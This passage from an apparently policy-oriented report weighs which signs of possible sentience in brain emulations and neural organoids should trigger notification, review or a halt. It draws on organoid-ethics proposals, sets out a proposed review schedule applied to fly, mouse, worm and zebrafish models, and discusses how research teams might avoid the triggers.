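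A sleep–wake cycle that comes from copied circuits is more informative. The emulation sleeps because the mouse did and the copy works, so its sleep is evidence that the copy is accurate. If functionalism is right, accuracy makes experience more likely. But an inspector who has already confirmed that the copied arousal circuits work as they do in the mouse will learn little more by watching the emulation fall asleep. A failure to sleep would tell the inspector more, since it would reveal a fault in the copy.

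An emulation of a person would say that it was conscious, because the original person would have said so. A functionalist can take this as a sincere report, since the processes that produced the person's words also produce the emulation's. On IIT, an emulation running on a conventional computer would say the same words without experiencing anything. Both views predict the same statement, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

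Wood and colleagues find coordinated activity in organoids especially compelling because it emerges spontaneously, in tissue that organises itself once scientists supply nutrients and a scaffold. They think sceptics should have to explain why consciousness would be the one thing that fails to appear as the tissue matures. This argument is weaker for an emulation of an adult brain, which starts with its final wiring and may never change. Even in an organoid, the activity is not wholly independent of the human brain, since the cells follow human genetic instructions.

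When a feature arises unprompted, an inspector can rule out that someone added it to make the system look conscious. But the feature may still be common in systems that feel nothing. Flat layers of cultured neurons, for example, produce rhythms spontaneously. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the feature occurs in sentient systems than in non-sentient ones, and the feature's origin matters only because it affects that comparison.

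A copied feature is most useful as evidence of an accurate copy when the team did not use it to build or tune the model. Suppose a team copies a mouse's brain to study vision and tunes the copy only to match recordings from awake mice. If the emulation later begins to sleep, and sleeps longer after a long period awake, the copied circuits are probably producing behavior that the team never fitted. That would be much better evidence than a good match to the original recordings. For this to be convincing, the team would need to record, before the first run, which features it had fitted.

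## Which landmarks could trigger review, and at which steps?

A landmark can justify questioning a team even if it doesn't show whether the emulation feels anything. The closest thing to a system of such triggers comes from research on neural organoids, where bioethicists have proposed several but disagree about how early precautions should start.

### Triggers for organoids

In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu (2020) match each organoid to the stage of fetal brain development it resembles. They think the ordinary rules for stem cells and donated tissue are enough for organoids below the equivalent of 20 weeks. From 20 weeks, researchers should assume the organoid could be conscious. Researchers would then have to show that the expected benefits outweigh the harm and that non-conscious material could not be used instead. They should also use as few organoids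 as possible, with no more capacity for suffering than the experiment needs. Further limits apply to mature organoids that can interact with their surroundings and so might develop advanced mental abilities. Researchers should test for those abilities and meet any needs that come with them, which might include company.

Koplin and Savulescu cite estimates that consciousness starts at about 25 weeks and pain at about 30, but they chose 20 weeks because they could not rule out an earlier start. Research could continue past that stage. Laboratories already experiment on mice, which are conscious, and Koplin and Savulescu think experiments on conscious organoids could sometimes be justified too.

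Birch and Browning (2021), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, reply that 20 weeks is not cautious enough, since others have argued for 12. Because the evidence about fetuses is so uncertain, they would rather look for signs of sentience in the organoid itself than simply lower the number. Behaviour is little help, because an organoid has no way to do things like learning to give itself painkillers, which is some evidence of pain in an injured animal. Birch and Browning therefore rely on anatomy. They want precautions if an organoid contains a structure or mechanism that is sufficient for experience according to at least one serious theory of consciousness.

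Birch and Browning's warning signs are a recognisable midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate, the temporary layer under the fetal cortex. Any of these would bring the organoid under Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. The researchers would then need an ethical review to weigh harms against benefits and determine whether they could use fewer organoids, gentler methods or a simpler alternative. Birch and Browning deliberately set a low bar, counting a working midbrain as a warning sign even though they consider the evidence for Merker's midbrain theory fairly weak. Browning and Veit (2023) restate this test.

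This test would be hard to apply to software. Few organoids have a midbrain, but nearly every brain model has feedback loops, and under recurrent processing theory a small loop might be enough for experience. Almost every emulation would qualify, including many that run on a laptop. A scheme for emulation needs either a narrower test or a response light enough to apply to almost every project.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) reports that there is no agreement on which "hallmarks" would show that an organoid is sentient. It recommends that scientists, funders, regulators and others work out a list together. An organoid might need closer attention if it becomes as complex as the brain of a protected animal, if a computer lets it interact with the outside world, or if the researchers are trying to reproduce responses to pain. Such a sign would trigger a mandatory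 review on top of the usual checks, but would not halt the project. Institutions would also log every neural organoid project, and researchers would update the entry if their plans changed.

Emily Jackson, who chaired the council's working group, explains in an article for the Progress Educational Trust that the guidance would cover experimental steps as well as features of the organoid. Steps are especially useful triggers for emulation projects because a review can take place beforehand.

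A committee that monitors for signs of consciousness also needs to know which results should cause concern. In April 2025 China issued ethics guidelines for organoid research that call for several kinds of monitoring for such signs, including EEG. But the guidelines set no numerical thresholds, according to a commentary cited by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

*Neural Organoids* (2026), an article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* with the same main title as the Nuffield report, argues against special precautions for current organoids. It considers three reasons for thinking they might be sentient. The comparison with animals fails because cortical organoids have no pain sensors, do not combine information from several senses and do not behave. Most well-supported theories of consciousness assume a brain with specialised regions, which organoids lack, so measures developed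 on such brains may not work on them. Finally, panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, might imply that an organoid's parts have some experience, but it would not show that the experience mattered morally.

The article mainly objects that arguments for precaution slip between two meanings of "possible", "not impossible" and "likely". It would restrict research only when evidence shows a non-trivial likelihood that a type of organoid can have good or bad experiences. Researchers' duties would grow when warning signs appeared that were significant under more than one theory, whereas Birch and Browning would act on a single theory.

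These objections apply well to a simulated patch of cortex, which also has no pain sensors or behaviour, but much less to an accurate copy of a whole mouse brain. Such a copy would have the specialised regions that organoids lack, and with a virtual body it could sense its surroundings and behave like a mouse, at least outwardly. The main remaining doubt would be whether software can have experiences at all.

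The two sides also have less to disagree about if the response depends on the strength of the evidence. *The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) recommends graded regulation that changes as knowledge does. Under a graded scheme, regulators could require a project to file a form because of one weak sign, but could never impose a ban on that basis.

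### Notify, review or halt

*Notification* means that a team files a form and carries on working. A *review* means that the team must wait for approval from outside the project before it takes the next step. A *halt* stops a run that is already under way, and it can be temporary or end the project.

Suppose that a form takes one hour, a review takes 200 hours, and ending a project wastes 100,000 hours, while leaving a sentient emulation unprotected is as bad as wasting 20,000 hours. Under the inequality from the opening section, a form is worthwhile if the probability of sentience is above 0.005%, a review if it is above 1%, and ending the project if it is above 83%. The figure for the form is too low, since a form protects nothing unless someone acts on it. But the example shows why a landmark could justify a review without coming close to justifying ending the project. In the previous section's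 example, even perfect landmarks could not raise the probability of sentience above 40%.

### Combining landmarks

A regulator could require review only when a model meets several landmarks at once, for example when it copies an animal's wiring, has more than 100,000 neurons, runs in a closed loop and has plasticity. Each condition exempts some models that feel nothing, but it may also exempt some sentient ones.

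Suppose that there are 1,000 large models copied from animals, and 50 of them are sentient. Closed loops occur in 80% of the sentient models and 40% of the others, plasticity in 80% and 20%, and working arousal circuits in 80% and 10%. If these landmarks occur independently within each group, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule for review | Sentient models reviewed | Misses | False alarms |
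|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 40 | 10 | 380 |
| Plasticity | 40 | 10 | 190 |
| Closed loop and plasticity | 32 | 18 | 76 |
| Closed loop or plasticity | 48 | 2 | 494 |
| Any two of closed loop, plasticity and arousal circuits | 45 | 5 | 118 |

Compared with using plasticity alone, requiring both a loop and plasticity avoids 114 unnecessary reviews but misses eight more sentient models. Requiring both is better only if missing a sentient model is less than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Accepting either landmark is better than using plasticity alone if a miss is more than 38 times as bad. Requiring both therefore suits a disruptive response, such as a long halt, while accepting either suits a minor one, such as filling in a form.

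Requiring review when a model has any two of the three landmarks halves the misses compared with using plasticity alone, and causes fewer false alarms. Part of the improvement comes from adding arousal circuits, which in this example are rare in models that feel nothing. The rule would also be harder to avoid, because a team that left out one landmark would still need a review if its model had the other two.

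Landmarks are unlikely to be independent in a copied brain, so a rule that requires two of them would miss fewer sentient models than a calculation like this suggests. If the 40 sentient models with a closed loop were the same 40 that had plasticity, requiring both would miss no more sentient models than requiring either one alone.

### A schedule for emulation

The schedule below was devised for this report, and no regulator or laboratory has tried it. Its use of logging and review before risky steps comes from the organoid proposals.

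| Step | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | The model has more than 100,000 neurons, or represents at least 90% of an animal's nervous system | Notification |
| Before the first run | The model represents at least 90% of the brain of an animal that research law protects | Review |
| Before a run in a waking state | The model represents most of a mammal's cortex and has more than 100,000 quantities that change as it runs | Review |
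| Before adding the component that completes the pair | The model copies an animal's wiring, has more than 100,000 neurons, and will have two of a closed loop, plasticity and arousal circuits | Review |
| Before going beyond the declared plan | The team wants more copies, more total simulated time, new kinds of punishment or untested settings | New notification or review |
| During a run | A landmark appears that the team said would be absent, or copied pain circuits stay active after the stimulus ends | Halt until a review |

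A copied adult brain could reach several landmarks in its first second of activity. For mice and other protected animals, the schedule therefore requires a review before anything runs. Insects have little legal protection, so a fly emulation needs a review only when it has two of the three components. This matches how the law treats the animals themselves, but it also repeats the law's mistakes. If bees can suffer, the schedule would wrongly exempt a bee emulation that has a closed loop but neither of the other components.

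The trigger for waking cortex does not depend on where the wiring came from, so it could cover the planned Stanford model that The Transmitter describes. The minimum size exempts models that average over whole regions, such as the 998-node human brain model.

The schedule omits brain rhythms because they are so easy to produce. The response to a pulse matters mainly when reviewers must decide whether a model is in a waking state, or when its state changes unexpectedly. For example, if a team promised to keep a mouse emulation in a state like deep anaesthesia and its responses began to look like those of an awake mouse, the team would save the emulation's state and wait. A program could also monitor the copied pain circuits and stop a run within seconds, which matters if the emulation runs overnight at 20 times real speed.

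### Five projects

The table applies the schedule to four kinds of model that exist and one that does not.

| Project | Size | Waking response to a pulse | Arousal circuits | Closed loop | Plasticity | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm model with 136 neurons | Below both limits | Not tested | None reported | Yes | None reported | Nothing |
| Eon's embodied fly | Above 100,000 neurons | No, silent without input | None working | Yes | No | Notification |
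| Zebrafish larva, single circuits | Usually below both limits | Not tested | Usually none | Varies | Varies | Usually nothing |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Nearly 10 million neurons | Not shown | None, as it has no brainstem | No | No | Notification, and a review before a waking run |
| Future whole mouse | About 70 million neurons | Likely if the copy is accurate | Likely if the copy is accurate | If the team adds a body | If the team includes it | Review before the first run |

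The worm model represents only 45% of the animal's 302 neurons, and notification would be required only at 272. OpenWorm, an older project, covers all 302 according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, so its makers would have to file a notification. No worm model would need a review under this schedule, however well it learned. If further research made worm sentience a realistic possibility, the regulator would have to lower the size limit.

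Eon Systems would also only have to file a form, but adding plasticity to its fly would require a review. The brain-and-nerve-cord model by Minnick and colleagues would already need a review, because it has both a body and plasticity. That review would very probably be a false alarm. The reviewers might ask whether the team could get the same result with fewer or weaker punishments, and then approve the work the same day.

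A complete zebrafish emulation would be harder to classify. A team could stay outside European law by scanning a four-day-old larva, which cannot yet feed itself, and then letting the copy develop in simulation until it could hunt. Review should apply from the start if the scanned fish had reached the feeding stage, and otherwise once the emulation can catch virtual prey.

The Fugaku team has shown that its mouse cortex simulation can run but has not yet shown that it can reproduce waking activity. Further tuning could trigger a review even if the team added no neurons. The trigger would also apply to the Digital Brain, which imitates scans of an awake person. This would probably be another false alarm, because the model's wiring is only a statistical estimate. But the review would delay the team only briefly, and the reviewers could record why they were not worried.

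*Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body* (Barrientos, 2026) reports that Eon is aiming for a mouse emulation with 70 million neurons. Before the emulation's first run, reviewers would have the network file and the team's plan but no activity to examine. They could ask for a short run with no body and no stimulation of the pain circuits, and require another review before the team went further. Even that first run might involve some experience, so reviewers could not promise that it was harmless.

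### Avoiding the triggers

*Leaving out a component* is the simplest way to avoid a review. A team could give a fly emulation a body but keep its synapses fixed and disable its arousal circuits. The schedule should count any component that exists in the code, even one the team has switched off. Deleting a component because the experiment doesn't need it is not necessarily evasion. Koplin and Savulescu want researchers to use organoids with no more capacity for suffering than necessary, and suggest gene editing to reduce it. Deletion is a problem only when the missing part has little to do with experience, as when someone freezes the synapses of an emulation that can still feel pain.

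A worse loophole in the 90% limit is that a team could fall well below it by omitting the cerebellum, which contains more than half of a mouse's neurons. People can be conscious without a cerebellum, and a mouse emulation might be too. This model would still meet the trigger for waking cortex, which is a good reason to have overlapping triggers. But a fish has no cortex like a mammal's, so a zebrafish emulation with a large part missing might meet neither trigger.

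*Many short runs* could hide how much a team is doing. The schedule counts the total simulated time of all copies and depends on whether arousal circuits and plasticity are present, not on whether a run is long enough to show them. This prevents the problem as long as the logs are accurate.

Splitting the work between groups is harder to deal with. The trigger should apply when someone is about to run the parts together, much as Lewis and Holm propose for embryo models. Teams could also move that step to a country with weaker rules. Huang and colleagues list this practice, usually called "ethics dumping", among the problems facing organoid research.

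Remote access can also divide a project between the company that runs it and the customers who use it. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes the Swiss company FinalSpark, which lets customers stimulate cultured neurons over the internet for about $1,000 a month without having to disclose their purpose. If a company offered a brain emulation on the same terms, a customer could connect it to a world full of painful events without the company knowing. For remote services, the plan in the schedule should cover what customers may do, and there should be a new review if a customer wants to do more.

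*Hobbyists* don't need a laboratory or a company. Two days after the full male fly connectome came out, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed it controlling a fly in the game Minecraft, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). He used the AI model GPT-6 to do it, according to the headline of 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) reports hundreds of demonstrations by late September, including a virtual fly on a Mac desktop.

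A hobbyist who runs the whole map would exceed 100,000 neurons and have to file a form, but hardly anyone would file it. The publishers of a popular simulator could instead file one form covering its ordinary uses. Few of the demonstrations would need a review, since Mineault found that most of those he could check had no full loop from sensation to movement. Pursuing the rest would be out of proportion to the risk. Webb feels uneasy about the experiments, but he thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient, and he would not want people to stop.

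A mouse would be a more serious case. A regulator could require a review before anyone publishes a runnable whole-mouse model, while leaving the map free for other research. But Smith went from a map to a moving fly in two days, so this rule might not delay a running mouse model for long. Limited computing power may not prevent one for long either. Schons's estimate of one to ten million operations per neuron per second implies between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 70 million neurons. One high-end graphics card can manage roughly 10¹⁴ under ideal conditions, though it has far too little memory to store all the synapses.

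### What a better landmark could fix

Many of the false alarms come from not knowing which features matter. If scientists identified a circuit that mice need to feel pain, reviewers could look for it and pay less attention to neuron counts, bodies and plasticity. Deleting that circuit would make an emulation safer, at least with respect to pain, and teams could no longer avoid review by omitting the cerebellum. A better landmark would also replace the arbitrary 90% limit and might show whether a worm or a four-day-old fish needs protection.

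Looking for such a landmark has its own risks. *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey* (McKeown, 2023) describes a dilemma for organoid research. Scientists need to distinguish conscious organoids from the rest, but they also seem to have a reason not to find out how, because success could mean making organoids that suffer. Emulation researchers can avoid some of this problem by starting with people, who can consent and describe what they feel, as in the experiments that produced the perturbational complexity index. They face the problem again when they have to check that the landmark means the same thing in software.

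No landmark can reveal a run that nobody reports. A team can falsify its logs, and once a model is public, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it in private. Landmarks also cannot determine how many unnecessary reviews are acceptable to avoid one miss. Two regulators could agree on every number in the table of combined rules and still choose different rules. A regulator who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should prefer a rule that requires both a closed loop and plasticity over one that requires plasticity alone, but a regulator who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad should not.
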